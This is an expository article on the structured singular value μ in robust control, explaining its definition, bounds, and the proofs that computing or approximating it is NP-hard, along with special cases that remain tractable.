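# The NP-hardness of computing the structured singular value, and the use of bounds in its place

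## What the structured singular value measures

The structured singular value, written μ, measures how much modelling error a feedback system can tolerate before it may become unstable. It is used in robust control, the part of control engineering that deals with systems whose mathematical models are partly wrong. John Doyle introduced it in 1982, and by the early 1990s commercial software could compute bounds on it. Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, which means roughly that no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless a widely held conjecture of computer science is false. Engineers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on μ instead.

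### Pulling the uncertainty out of the loop

A feedback controller measures what a machine does and corrects it, as an autopilot reads an aircraft's pitch and moves the elevator. The engineer designs the controller K for a model G of the machine, and the model is usually wrong in more than one place. Suppose the actuator delivers 1 + δ₁ times its command and the sensor reports 1 + δ₂ times the true output, where δ₁ and δ₂ are unknown. Treil's *The Gap Between Complex Structured Singular Value µ and Its Upper Bound* gives this kind of loop, with independent errors in the control and measurement channels, as a natural case for using μ.

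Write u₁ for the command that reaches the actuator and u₂ for the true output. The errors are then v₁ = δ₁u₁ and v₂ = δ₂u₂, and one can treat them as signals that somebody injects from outside. Everything left in the loop is known, so a fixed matrix M gives u in terms of v. With one input and one output, and a semicolon between rows, it is

M = 1/(1 + GK) · [−GK, −K; G, −GK].

The unknowns are now isolated in the block-diagonal matrix Δ = diag(δ₁, δ₂), and the system reduces to two equations, u = Mv and v = Δu. Together they give (I − MΔ)u = 0. If I − MΔ is invertible, the only solution is u = 0, so the loop carries no signals without an input. If I − MΔ is singular, that is, if det(I − MΔ) = 0, there are also nonzero solutions of any size, so signals can circulate without an input. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, call the loop "unstable" in that case.

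In the example one can check that this is the right condition. Multiplying out gives

det(I − MΔ) = [1 + GK(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)] / (1 + GK),

and the numerator is the textbook expression whose zeros mark the instability of the loop with its true actuator and sensor.

The same method works for any number of uncertain parts. Packard and Doyle apply it to a mass on a spring with a damper, where the mass, damping and stiffness are each known only to within some percentage. Their Δ is diag(δ_m, δ_c, δ_k), and they put the percentages into M as weights so that each δ lies between −1 and 1. When several such components make up a larger system, collecting the known parts in M and the unknown parts in Δ always gives Δ the block-diagonal structure that the name refers to, because the error in one component has no direct connection to the signals of another.

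### The definition

The size of a matrix here is its largest singular value, written σ̄: the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a block-diagonal Δ this is simply the size of its largest block. The definition is then

μ(M) = 1 / min{σ̄(Δ) : Δ has the allowed structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0},

with μ(M) = 0 if no allowed Δ makes I − MΔ singular. The minimum itself, 1/μ, is the stability margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that breaks the loop. A large μ is bad news.

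μ depends on the block structure as much as on M. A block can be a single unknown number, or the same unknown number repeated along the diagonal (δI), which happens when one physical parameter enters the equations in several places. It can also be a full matrix of unknown entries, which suits a component with several inputs and outputs whose neglected dynamics nobody has modelled. Numbers can be real or complex. A mass or a stiffness is real. Neglected dynamics change both the strength and the timing of an oscillation, and a complex number records both, as gain and phase. Engineers speak of real μ when all the uncertain blocks are real, of complex μ when all are complex, and of mixed μ when there are some of each.

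Packard and Doyle admit that working with μ instead of the margin is partly a matter of taste, but complex μ has convenient properties. It stays finite, it varies continuously with M, and multiplying M by a number α multiplies μ by |α|. However, it is not a norm. The matrices [0, 1; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 1, 0] each have μ = 0 for two independent scalars, because neither lets a signal return to where it started. Their sum does let a signal return, and it has μ = 1.

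### One number per frequency

M is a constant matrix in the definition, but G and K are dynamic systems whose response depends on the signal's frequency. At each frequency ω, M(iω) is a complex matrix with its own value of μ. The peak of μ over all frequencies determines how much error the loop can tolerate. If the loop is stable without error and the error grows gradually, the system's natural modes also shift gradually. The first mode to stop decaying must pass through a steady oscillation at some frequency, where det(I − MΔ) = 0. The loop therefore remains stable under every allowed perturbation of size up to β exactly when μ is below 1/β at every frequency.

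In the actuator-and-sensor loop with GK = 1/s, a pure integrator, the determinant vanishes at frequency ω when (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) = −iω. With complex δ's, the two factors must together shift the phase by 90 degrees, so at least one must contribute 45 degrees or more, which requires a δ of magnitude at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. Setting δ₁ = δ₂ = −0.5 − 0.5i attains this minimum at ω = 0.5. Complex μ therefore peaks at √2 at that frequency, and the margin is about 0.71.

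If the two errors are real gain errors, the left-hand side is real, and no perturbation can satisfy the equation except at ω = 0, where δ₁ = −1 does. The margin is 1, so the loop fails only when the actuator or the sensor loses all its gain. The analysis with complex errors is correct for that larger set of perturbations, but it underestimates the margin by almost a third if the errors are known to be real. Real μ in this example jumps from 1 at zero frequency to 0 at every other frequency. Packard and Doyle warn about such discontinuities, which cast doubt on purely real μ as a measure of robustness, since every model has finite precision. They add that μ is continuous under mild assumptions in mixed problems with some complex uncertainty.

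### What the small-gain test left out

Before μ, the standard tool was the small-gain test, which goes back to George Zames. If M multiplies the size of any signal by at most g, and Δ by less than 1/g, then each trip around the loop shrinks the signal and the loop is stable. The test needs only the largest singular value of M at each frequency. Treil notes that the test is exact when Δ may be any stable system, so the margin equals one divided by the peak gain of M.

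The singular-value test ignores the zeros in Δ, however, so its guarantee can be far too conservative. With the output in metres, the integrator loop has G = 1/s and K = 1. The largest singular value of M peaks at about 1.62, so the test guarantees stability for errors up to 0.62, fairly close to the true limit of 0.71. If the output is in centimetres instead, G = 100/s and K = 0.01. The physical system is the same, but the peak rises to about 100 and the guarantee shrinks to 0.01.

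Michael Safonov and Doyle both tried to remove this defect. In *Stability margins of diagonally perturbed multivariable feedback systems*, Safonov (1981) looked for a better stability margin for diagonal perturbations, found exact calculation impractical, and gave an easily computed lower bound on the margin that improved on singular values. His margin is essentially 1/μ, and Treil points out that it came before μ. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982) introduced the name in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*. They wanted a "nonconservative" measure, meaning a condition both necessary and sufficient for the system to pass.

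A year later, Doyle, Wall and Stein (1983) explained the engineering complaint in more detail in *Advanced Topics in Robustness for Multivariable Control*. Designers had to move every known source of error to one reference point in the loop and then cover the result with a single larger, unstructured error. This can overstate the danger by an arbitrarily large factor. Their "Small μ Theorem" replaces the largest singular value in the small-gain test with μ.

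The new test also covers performance. Suppose a designer wants the autopilot to keep pitch errors small as well as to stay stable. Doyle and colleagues add a fictitious uncertain block at the point where the error appears, with a weight that reflects the specification. If μ of the enlarged system stays below 1, the actual system meets the specification for every allowed variation in the original blocks. The one restriction in the 1983 theory was that all variations had to be complex. In *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, Doyle (1985) also considered parameters known to be real.

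### Two extreme structures and a small matrix

For two structures μ reduces to ordinary linear algebra. If Δ is a single complex number repeated, Δ = δI, then I − δM is singular exactly when 1/δ is an eigenvalue of M. The smallest such δ comes from the largest eigenvalue, so μ equals the spectral radius ρ(M), the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues. If Δ is one full complex block with no zeros imposed, the small-gain argument is exact and μ = σ̄(M). Every other complex structure lies between these two. It allows at least the perturbations δI and at most all matrices, and allowing more perturbations can only raise μ. Hence

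ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ̄(M).

With real blocks the right-hand inequality survives. The left-hand one can fail, since the δ that matches a complex eigenvalue is no longer available.

The largest singular value can exceed μ by an arbitrarily large factor. Treil uses the matrix M = [1, R; 0, 1] with two independent complex scalars. Then I − MΔ = [1 − δ₁, −Rδ₂; 0, 1 − δ₂], whose determinant, (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂), does not depend on R. The loop fails only when δ₁ or δ₂ equals 1, so μ = 1 for every R. The largest singular value is (R + √(R² + 4))/2, which is close to R when R is large. At R = 100, the small-gain test certifies perturbations only up to about 0.01, although the true margin is 1.

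The small-gain test allows for a perturbation Δ with 1/R in the lower left corner and zeros everywhere else. This perturbation has size only 1/R and makes det(I − MΔ) = 0, but the structure rules it out because its nonzero entry feeds the first channel's signal into the second channel's error. The loop in centimetres had the same problem, since at zero frequency its M is this matrix with R = 100, apart from signs and the order of the channels. Choosing better units for the signals fixes the problem, and D-scaling, the upper bound that engineers use, is a systematic search for the best units.

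The lower bound ρ can be just as uninformative. The matrix [a, a; −a, −a], with a positive, has only zero eigenvalues, so ρ = 0. Its determinant condition is a(δ₁ − δ₂) = 1. The smallest solution is δ₁ = 1/(2a) and δ₂ = −1/(2a), so μ = 2a. An engineer who varied one parameter at a time would find failure only at size 1/a, twice the true margin. Engineers did test uncertainties one at a time, and Doyle and colleagues remark that the gap between the result of such tests and the small-gain result may be arbitrarily large.

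### Certificates and counterexamples

An upper bound on μ guarantees that the loop stays stable under all sufficiently small allowed perturbations. If a computation proves that μ is at most 1.25 at every frequency, then no allowed perturbation smaller than 1/1.25 = 0.8 can destabilize the loop. In practice, a lower bound comes from a search that finds a specific destabilizing perturbation Δ. If the search shows that μ is at least 1, it has found an allowed Δ of size 1 that destabilizes the loop, which an engineer can check in simulation. Together, these two bounds leave open whether an allowed perturbation of size between 0.8 and 1 can destabilize the loop.

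Both bounds can be poor, with different consequences. Suppose that the true μ is 1.25 and the upper bound is 2. The certificate then covers errors only up to 0.5, although the system can tolerate errors up to almost 0.8. Because the certificate is conservative, the engineer may slow down the controller or buy a better sensor unnecessarily. Suppose instead that the lower bound is 0.5. The search has found a failure at size 2 and missed the one at 0.8. The failure it found is real, but only the upper bound can show that the system is safe against smaller errors. An engineer who assumes the system is safe because the search found no smaller counterexample will release a system that fails at less than half the supposed margin.

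### Decision problems, P and NP

Statements about how hard μ is to compute use terms from complexity theory, which Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) explain for control engineers in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*. The theory mostly concerns decision problems, whose answer is yes or no. The natural decision problem for μ is to determine, given a matrix M, a block structure and a number k, whether μ(M) is at least k, which means whether an allowed perturbation Δ of size at most 1/k makes I − MΔ singular. Computing μ answers this immediately, and a method that answers it quickly for every k can also approximate μ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, so little is lost by studying the yes-or-no version.

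An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of bits in the input. The class P contains the decision problems that have such an algorithm. Computing a determinant, inverting a matrix and solving a linear program can all be done in polynomial time.

For a real matrix M and n separate real unknowns δ, each between −1/k and 1/k, μ is at least k exactly when some choice of the unknowns makes the determinant of I − MΔ zero. The determinant changes linearly with each δ when the others are fixed, so its lowest value occurs at a corner, where every δ is at one of its two limits. Since the determinant is 1 at Δ = 0, it reaches zero within these limits exactly when it is zero or negative at some corner. Checking a corner is easy, but there are 2ⁿ of them, which is about a million for 20 unknowns and more than 10¹⁸ for 60.

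Deciding whether μ is at least k is a typical problem in NP, the class of decision problems in which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is the bad corner. Complexity theorists call such a proof a "certificate", which is confusing here because an engineer would call the bad corner a counterexample. An engineer's certificate proves that μ is less than k, and the definition of NP does not guarantee a short proof of that.

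A polynomial reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that turns each case of A into a case of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that NP contains problems to which every other problem in NP reduces. Blondel and Tsitsiklis give the example of zero-one integer programming, the problem of deciding whether a set of linear constraints has a solution in which every variable is 0 or 1. Any problem to which one of these problems reduces is NP-hard. A proof that μ is NP-hard must therefore reduce a problem already known to be hard to the computation of μ. A reduction in the other direction would not show that μ is hard. If anyone found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard μ, every problem in NP would have one and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that the two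 classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. Blondel and Tsitsiklis stress that people routinely solve many NP-hard problems with methods that could take exponential time but seldom do in practice. Some NP-hard problems also become easy if an answer within one per cent of the best is acceptable, while others are hard even to approximate.

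## Proofs that μ is NP-hard to compute and to approximate

The first hardness proof that applies to μ came from linear algebra. In a 1988 report, Svatopluk Poljak and Jiří Rohn asked how much the entries of an invertible matrix can change before the matrix can become singular. James Demmel outlined their proof in a 1992 paper, as Rump (1997) notes in *Bounds for the Componentwise Distance to the Nearest Singular Matrix*. The journal version, *Checking robust nonsingularity is NP-hard* (Poljak and Rohn, 1993), proves that it is NP-hard to decide, given square matrices A₀, A₁, …, A_k, whether A₀ + r₁A₁ + … + r_kA_k is invertible for every choice of the numbers r₁, …, r_k between 0 and 1.

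### From cutting a network to a singular matrix

Their proof starts from max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible are cut, meaning that they run between the groups. Deciding whether some division cuts at least K links is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. *P-matrix recognition is co-NP-complete* (Foniok, 2007) sets out the reduction in full, and *Checking positive definiteness or stability of symmetric interval matrices is NP-hard* (Rohn, 1994) gives a shorter version, which runs as follows.

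For a network with n points and e links, let A be the n × n matrix with n in every diagonal position, −1 wherever a link connects two points, and 0 elsewhere. Describe a division of the points by a vector z with entries 1 for one group and −1 for the other. If the division cuts c links, then

zᵀAz = n² − 2e + 4c,

so the best cut is the one with the largest zᵀAz. Call this largest value r.

Subtracting zzᵀ/(zᵀAz) from the inverse matrix A⁻¹ gives a singular matrix, because the result sends the nonzero vector Az to z − z = 0. The subtraction changes every entry of A⁻¹ by exactly 1/(zᵀAz) in absolute value. Taking z from the best cut therefore makes A⁻¹ singular with changes of size 1/r.

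Rohn also shows that no smaller changes make A⁻¹ singular. Suppose that A′ differs from A⁻¹ by at most 1/L in each entry and that A′x = 0 for some nonzero x. Let z be the vector of signs of the entries of x. Then the sum of the |xᵢ| equals zᵀx, which equals zᵀA(A⁻¹ − A′)x. This is at most 1/L times the sum of the |xᵢ| times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of zᵀA. The diagonal of A is large enough that the sum for zᵀA equals zᵀAz. Hence zᵀAz is at least L, and some cut is at least as large as L requires.

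A triangle, with three points and three links, is the smallest interesting case. Any division that separates one point from the other two cuts two links, and no division cuts all three. The formula gives r = 9 − 6 + 8 = 11. The matrix A⁻¹ has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, and with z = (1, 1, −1) the nearest singular matrix is

(1/44) · [18, 7, 15; 7, 18, 15; 15, 15, 18].

This becomes a μ problem when each of the nine entries of A⁻¹ has its own unknown real error δ. Factoring A⁻¹ out of the determinant turns the condition for singularity into det(I − MΔ) = 0, where M is a 9 × 9 matrix whose entries are the entries of A with their signs reversed. The smallest destabilizing perturbation has size 1/11, so μ = 11. With the same construction, a fast algorithm for μ would find the largest cut in any network. Real μ is therefore NP-hard even when M is real and no unknown appears twice.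 The problem is NP-complete in this case because a bad corner proves a yes answer, as the previous section explained.

This also matters for engineers' certificates, which prove a "no" answer to the question in NP. If every safe system of this kind had a short proof of safety, every problem in NP would have short proofs of its "no" answers, and most computer scientists doubt that. Foniok's subject is a version of the question of whether a system is safe. A P-matrix is a square matrix whose principal minors, the determinants of the submatrices that use the same rows as columns, are all positive. Gregory Coxson extended the max-cut reduction to prove that recognizing P-matrices is co-NP-complete, so it is among the hardest of the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Rump (2003) notes in *Perron-Frobenius Theory for Complex Matrices* that, for a real M with separate real unknowns,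 μ is below r exactly when (rI − M)⁻¹(rI + M) is a P-matrix, provided that r is not an eigenvalue of M.

Arkadi Nemirovskii independently reached similar results in *Several NP-hard problems arising in robust stability analysis* (1993). He studied interval matrices, which are families of matrices whose entries range independently over given intervals. He proved that it is NP-hard to check whether all the matrices in such a family are nonsingular, whether all are stable, whether all have norm at most 1, and, in the symmetric case, whether all are positive semidefinite. His paper and Poljak and Rohn's appeared in the same journal volume, although, according to Blondel and Tsitsiklis, Poljak and Rohn had submitted theirs about two years earlier.

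Nemirovskii's reduction starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. It shows that stability is hard to check even if the only uncertain entries lie in one row and one column. But partition is hard only when the integers have many digits, so his proof left open the possibility that matrices whose entries have few digits are easy to check. The max-cut reduction uses small numbers and rules this out for nonsingularity. Coxson then combined the two approaches to rule it out for the other problems.

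A single uncertain row and column also make the μ problem smaller. Fu and Dasgupta (1997), in *Computational Complexity of Real Structured Singular Value in ℓp Setting*, place an unknown row xᵀ and an unknown column y around the inverse of a positive definite matrix. With the A of the max-cut reduction, which is positive definite, this gives

det [1, xᵀ; y, A⁻¹] = (1 − xᵀAy)/det A.

The determinant vanishes when xᵀAy = 1. If the entries of x and y may have size up to β, the largest value of xᵀAy is β²r, so μ = √r. The triangle now needs six unknowns instead of nine, and its μ is √11, or about 3.32.

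### A quadratic program as a feedback loop

Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994), in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, gave a proof closer to control engineering that also covers mixed μ. They start from the quadratic program of maximizing |q(x)|, where q(x) = xᵀAx + pᵀx + c, A is any symmetric matrix, and each xᵢ lies between a lower and an upper limit. If q curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the program is indefinite, and a search that only climbs can stop at a point far from the best. Murty and Kabadi (1987) proved that deciding whether the maximum reaches a given value k is NP-hard.

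The reduction treats the limits on x as uncertainty and the objective as a performance specification. Let x̄ᵢ be the midpoint of the interval for xᵢ and wᵢ half its width. Every allowed value of xᵢ has the form

xᵢ = x̄ᵢ + kwᵢδᵢ, with δᵢ real and |δᵢ| ≤ 1/k.

The box of allowed x's has become a set of real perturbations of size at most 1/k.

A loop with input signal s then computes q. One copy of the δ's multiplies kws to produce (x − x̄)s, and adding x̄s gives xs. Multiplying by A gives Axs. The quadratic term xᵀAx contains x twice, so the loop uses a second copy of every δ. Adding the linear and constant terms gives the output q(x)s.

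Finally, close the loop through one more uncertain number δ₀, which plays the part of the fictitious performance block described in the previous section. The signal returns as δ₀q(x)s, and it can sustain itself only if δ₀q(x) = 1. In matrix form,

M = [0, 0, kw; kA, 0, kAx̄; x̄ᵀA + pᵀ, wᵀ, q(x̄)],

Δ = diag(δ₁, …, δₙ, δ₁, …, δₙ, δ₀),

det(I − MΔ) = 1 − δ₀q(x).

Since |δ₀| is at most 1/k, the determinant can be zero if and only if |q(x)| is at least k somewhere in the box. Therefore, the maximum of |q| over the box is at least k if and only if μ(M) is at least k. The μ problem has fewer than four times as many parameters as the quadratic program, so converting the quadratic program into a μ problem is fast.

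Max-cut on the triangle shows the construction in numbers. Give each point a variable xᵢ between −1 and 1. The function

q = (3 − x₁x₂ − x₂x₃ − x₁x₃)/2

counts the links cut when every xᵢ is 1 or −1. It is linear in each variable separately, so its largest and smallest values over the whole box lie at corners, and they are 2 and 0. In this case x̄ = 0, w = (1, 1, 1), p = 0 and c = 3/2, and A has zeros on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere. The matrix M is

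```
  0      0      0      0    0    0    k
  0      0      0      0    0    0    k
  0      0      0      0    0    0    k
  0    -k/4   -k/4     0    0    0    0
-k/4     0    -k/4     0    0    0    0
-k/4   -k/4     0      0    0    0    0
  0      0      0      1    1    1   3/2
```

and the determinant works out to

det(I − MΔ) = 1 − δ₀[3 − k²(δ₁δ₂ + δ₂δ₃ + δ₁δ₃)]/2.

To test whether some division cuts at least two links, we set k = 2. Choosing δ₁ = δ₂ = δ₀ = 1/2 and δ₃ = −1/2 makes the bracket equal to 4 and the determinant 0. No smaller perturbation makes the determinant 0, so μ = 2 and some division does cut at least two links. To test for three links, we set k = 3. With δ's no larger than 1/3 in magnitude, half the bracket is at most 2, so δ₀ would have to be at least 1/2 to make the determinant 0. This exceeds the limit of 1/3, so no division cuts three links.

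At k = 3, μ is about 2.33, although the largest cut is 2. The two values can differ because perturbations larger than 1/k correspond to points outside the box, so the reduction preserves only the answer to the yes-or-no question. Each k has its own M, and a few values of k are enough to find the maximum.

Because q(x) is a real number, it makes no difference whether δ₀ is real or complex. Choosing it real proves that computing real μ is NP-hard, and choosing it complex proves the same for mixed μ. Adding a complex block that has no effect to a hard real problem would also prove the mixed result, but in this construction the complex block is essential. If one removes δ₀, the determinant equals 1 for all values of the other δ's, and μ drops to 0. Braatz and colleagues state their theorem for problems in which the complex blocks raise μ above the value that the real blocks give alone. They regard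 these as the practical problems, since models of real systems always leave out some dynamics.

### Complex μ

The construction fails if all the δ's are complex. In the triangle, setting x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = i makes each product of two x's equal to −1, so q = 3, as if the division had cut all three links. The same substitution works for every network, so with complex variables the maximum of |q| is always the total number of links, which is easy to count. A proof for complex μ therefore needed a different hard problem.

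Toker and Özbay (1998), in *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems in multidimensional systems*, proved three control problems NP-hard for purely complex uncertainty. The first two are analysis problems, which are to decide whether μ(M) is below 1 for a single matrix and whether μ stays below 1 at all frequencies for a given system. The third is a design problem, which is to decide whether any controller can keep μ below 1 at all frequencies. As Blondel and Tsitsiklis describe the proof for μ, Toker and Özbay first showed that a suitable quadratic program in complex variables is NP-hard and then reduced it to computing μ with blocks of the form δI, where every δ is complex.

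Exact computation is therefore hard in general for every block type. Complex and real μ differ, however, in how well fast algorithms can approximate them. The theorems on the gap between μ and its upper bound address this difference.

### How close can a fast algorithm get to real μ?

Engineers rarely need μ to many digits. A fast algorithm that was always accurate to within, say, ten per cent, or even a factor of two, would be enough. In the 1990s, three results made it progressively less likely that such an algorithm could be found for real μ.

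Coxson and DeMarco showed in 1994 that the max-cut reduction extends a known limit on approximating max-cut to μ. Unless P = NP, polynomial-time algorithms cannot approximate μ with arbitrarily small relative error, although approximation within a factor of two could still have been possible. Toker proved a much stronger result, according to Fu (1997) in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*. For some very large constant C and very small positive ε, it is NP-hard to compute an upper bound that always stays within Cn^(1−ε) times μ, where n is the size of M. The worst-case error of any fast method must therefore grow almost in proportion to n.

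Fu showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether real μ is zero, which removed the remaining hope of a general guarantee. He starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about variables that are true or false. A 3-SAT problem is a set of clauses, each listing three conditions, such as "x₃ is true, or x₆ is false, or x₈ is true". The question is whether some assignment of the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause.

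Fu writes 1 for true and 0 for false and builds a polynomial out of penalties. The term xᵢ²(xᵢ − 1)² is zero only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. For each clause he adds up the conditions, so that the example gives y = x₃ + (1 − x₆) + x₈. When the x's are 0 or 1, y counts how many of the three conditions hold. The penalty for the clause is

(1 − y)²(1 − y/2)²(1 − y/3)²,

which vanishes if y is 1, 2 or 3 and equals 1 if y is 0. The sum of all these penalties is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly at the assignments that satisfy every clause. Fu first checks whether the all-false assignment works. If it does, the problem is solved. If not, the sum is positive at x = 0, and he divides by its value there to get a polynomial f with f(0) = 1.

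The remaining step is to write f as det(I − ΔM). A one-variable example shows how this works. For f = (1 − x)², take M = [2, −1; 1, 0] and Δ = xI. Then

det(I − xM) = (1 − 2x) · 1 + x · x = (1 − x)².

The variable x must appear twice in Δ because f contains x². Fu gives a procedure that does the same for any polynomial with f(0) = 1. It removes one product at a time by adding a row and a column to the matrix. For his f, both the running time and the final size of M grow only polynomially.

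If some assignment satisfies the clauses, f vanishes at a nonzero vector of zeros and ones. This vector has size 1, and f has no smaller zero, so μ = 1. If no assignment satisfies the clauses, f has no real zero, so the loop tolerates perturbations of every size and μ = 0.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm computes an upper bound that never exceeds K(n) times μ. The bound must be 0 when μ is 0 and positive when μ is 1. The algorithm would therefore solve 3-SAT, even if K(n) grew exponentially with n. The same argument rules out a polynomial-time lower bound that always reaches a fixed fraction of μ, however small. An algorithm whose absolute error is always below 1/2 would also distinguish 0 from 1, and so solve 3-SAT.

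The definition of μ measures perturbations by the largest |δᵢ|, but one could use another p-norm instead, such as the root of the sum of squares (p = 2). Fu and Dasgupta showed that real μ remains NP-hard for every rational p ≥ 1 if each unknown appears at least twice. This includes p = 2, even though maximizing a quadratic function under a single limit on the sum of squares is easy. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether the integers in a list can be given plus or minus signs so that they total zero. They left open the case where p is finite and the unknowns appear only once, and Blondel and Tsitsiklis still listed it as open in 2000.

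### What happens without repeated unknowns

Fu's theorem depends on the case μ = 0, which is hard only because the unknowns repeat. If M is real and each real unknown appears once, det(I − MΔ) is linear in each δ separately, so it reaches zero somewhere unless it is constant. Rump's 2003 paper gives a simple test for the constant case, where μ = 0. This happens exactly when M is acyclic, meaning that no chain of nonzero entries leads from a signal back to itself. The matrix [0, 1; 0, 0] of the previous section is an example. A computer can check this quickly even for large matrices.

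A guaranteed approximation also exists here. Replace every entry of M by its absolute value and compute the spectral radius ρ(|M|), an ordinary eigenvalue calculation. For real μ with separate unknowns, Rump proves that

ρ(|M|) / [(3 + 2√2)n] ≤ μ(M) ≤ ρ(|M|).

The upper bound thus never exceeds μ by a factor of more than about 5.83n. The bound is crude, since for some matrices it is too large by a factor of √n, but the 5.83n guarantee shows that Fu's result cannot hold for separate unknowns. The guarantee is compatible with Toker's result, because a factor proportional to n grows slightly faster than the n^(1−ε) that he excluded.

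Rump came to this bound through a conjecture by Demmel and Nicholas Higham about the distance from a matrix to the nearest singular one, with a separate limit on the change in each entry. Poljak and Rohn had shown that the exact distance is NP-hard to compute, but Demmel and Higham conjectured that it lies within a finite factor of a simple formula. Rump's first paper on the conjecture proved it with a factor of about 2.4n^1.7 and showed that no factor below n can hold in general. His *Almost sharp bounds on the componentwise distance to the nearest singular matrix* (1997) then reduced the factor to (3 + 2√2)n.

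If all entries have the same limit, as in the max-cut reduction, the factor n is enough. In the triangle problem with nine unknowns, the formula places the margin between 1/15 and 1/5, so μ is between 5 and 15. Its true value is 11. μ can therefore be estimated quickly, with guaranteed bounds, even in the problems used to prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard, although a factor of three may be too loose for an engineer deciding whether to release a controller.

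However, repeated unknowns are common in engineering models, and Fu's construction applies to structures that contain them. His result concerns the worst case over all matrices M. The matrices he constructs encode logical formulas and have little in common with a model of an aircraft.

### Jumps in real μ

The one-variable example also shows why real μ can mislead. A slight change to M gives [2, −(1 + ε); 1, 0]. With a single real unknown δ repeated twice, I − δM is singular when 1/δ is a real eigenvalue of M, and the eigenvalues are now 1 ± √(−ε). At ε = 0 they are both 1, so μ = 1. At ε = −0.0001 they are 1.01 and 0.99, so μ = 1.01. At ε = 0.0001 they are 1 ± 0.01i, so no real δ makes I − δM singular, and μ = 0. Changing a single entry by one part in ten thousand has made the margin infinite.

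Barmish, Khargonekar and colleagues (1990) showed in *Robustness margin need not be a continuous function of the problem data* that such jumps occur in the stability margins of control systems with real uncertainty. An engineer can therefore compute a huge margin for a model when a nearly identical model has an ordinary one.

All the cases in Fu's proof where μ = 1 lie on such a jump. His polynomial f reaches zero but never goes below it, so adding a tiny positive constant to f removes the zeros and makes μ fall to 0, whether or not the clauses have a satisfying assignment. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about systems in which small changes in the data have small effects.

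A common remedy is to add a little complex uncertainty to each real parameter. In the example, δ becomes δ + 0.01c, where c is complex and has the same size limit as δ. Then μ is 1.01 at ε = 0 and about 1.00 at ε = 0.0001, so it no longer jumps. *On Continuity/Discontinuity in Robustness Indicators* (1991) proposes another way to smooth the margin in real and mixed problems. *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins*, an older demonstration for MATLAB users, advises comparing the margins with and without a few per cent of unmodelled dynamics. If the margin without these dynamics is much larger, it depends too strongly on the details of the model, and the user should trust the margin that includes them. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, notes that users need this step only if they compute μ on a grid of frequencies, because its newer routine finds the correct margin without a grid.

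μ is NP-hard to compute even in some problems where it is continuous, so its jumps do not explain the hardness. One summary of the paper by Barmish and colleagues nevertheless says that the discontinuity explains the later proofs that the margin is intractable. Rump showed that real μ varies continuously with M when M is real and each unknown appears once, and the max-cut reduction proves that this case is NP-hard. Braatz and colleagues reached the same conclusion for mixed μ. A theorem that Packard and Pandey published in 1993 implies that mixed μ is continuous in problems such as those of the quadratic-program reduction, where the complex block raises μ above what the real blocks give alone, and these problems are also NP-hard. Admitting some complex uncertainty therefore makes the answer more meaningful but no easier to compute exactly.

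### Problems that remain tractable

The reductions show that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for μ fails on some matrices. They do not rule out computing μ exactly in polynomial time when there are few unknowns or when M has a special form.

The difficulty of computing μ depends more on the number of unknowns than on the size of M. Deciding whether μ is at least k means deciding whether a few polynomial equations and inequalities in the unknowns have a real solution. Blondel and Tsitsiklis cite an algorithm for such systems whose running time grows exponentially with the number of variables but only polynomially with the degree when that number is fixed. A large model with two or three uncertain parameters is therefore tractable in principle. For separate real unknowns and a real M, one can check the corners, which is practical for around 20 unknowns. Complex unknowns have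 no corners to check, and Rump lists as an open problem whether any finite set of tests determines μ, even if each unknown appears only once.

If M has rank one, μ is easy to compute for any block structure, as Braatz and colleagues note. The reason is that M then has the form uvᵀ, and

det(I − MΔ) = 1 − vᵀΔu,

which is linear in all the unknowns together. For separate scalars and real u and v, each δᵢ contributes most when uᵢvᵢδᵢ is positive and |δᵢ| is as large as possible, so μ is the sum of the |uᵢvᵢ|. The matrix [a, a; −a, −a] of the previous section is the product of the column (a, −a) and the row (1, 1), which gives μ = 2a at once.

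Products of different unknowns make the general problem hard. Blondel and Tsitsiklis illustrate this with the characteristic polynomial, whose roots determine whether a system is stable. If its coefficients are linear in the uncertain parameters, an algorithm by Athanasios Sideris checks stability for all parameter values in polynomial time. If the coefficients may contain products of two parameters, the problem is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree one. The proof uses the polynomial s + K − N, where N is a sum of terms in the parameters that gives the number of clauses of a logical formula that hold. The root is N − K, so the family is stable exactly when no assignment satisfies K or more clauses.

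For some matrices, μ is easy to compute because simple bounds on it coincide. If M is real and symmetric, its eigenvalues are real and its spectral radius equals its largest singular value. Then ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ̄(M) holds even for real blocks, and μ(M) equals both bounds. The same argument works for complex blocks if M is normal, meaning that it commutes with its conjugate transpose. Rump shows that μ(M) also equals ρ(M) if no entry of M is negative and all the unknowns are separate scalars, because the worst case occurs when the unknowns all have the same sign and size. Feedback loops rarely have such matrices, since a controller that corrects errors usually introduces minus signs.

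Braatz and colleagues, who proved hardness results for μ, called it "futile to pursue exact methods" for general real or mixed problems that are not small. They said practical algorithms were still possible and advised engineers to keep working on them. They suggested approximation, heuristics, local search, and branch and bound, which splits the set of perturbations into pieces and computes bounds for each piece. Numerical work by Young, Newlin and Doyle had persuaded them that a combination of these methods could approximate μ in polynomial time for typical problems.

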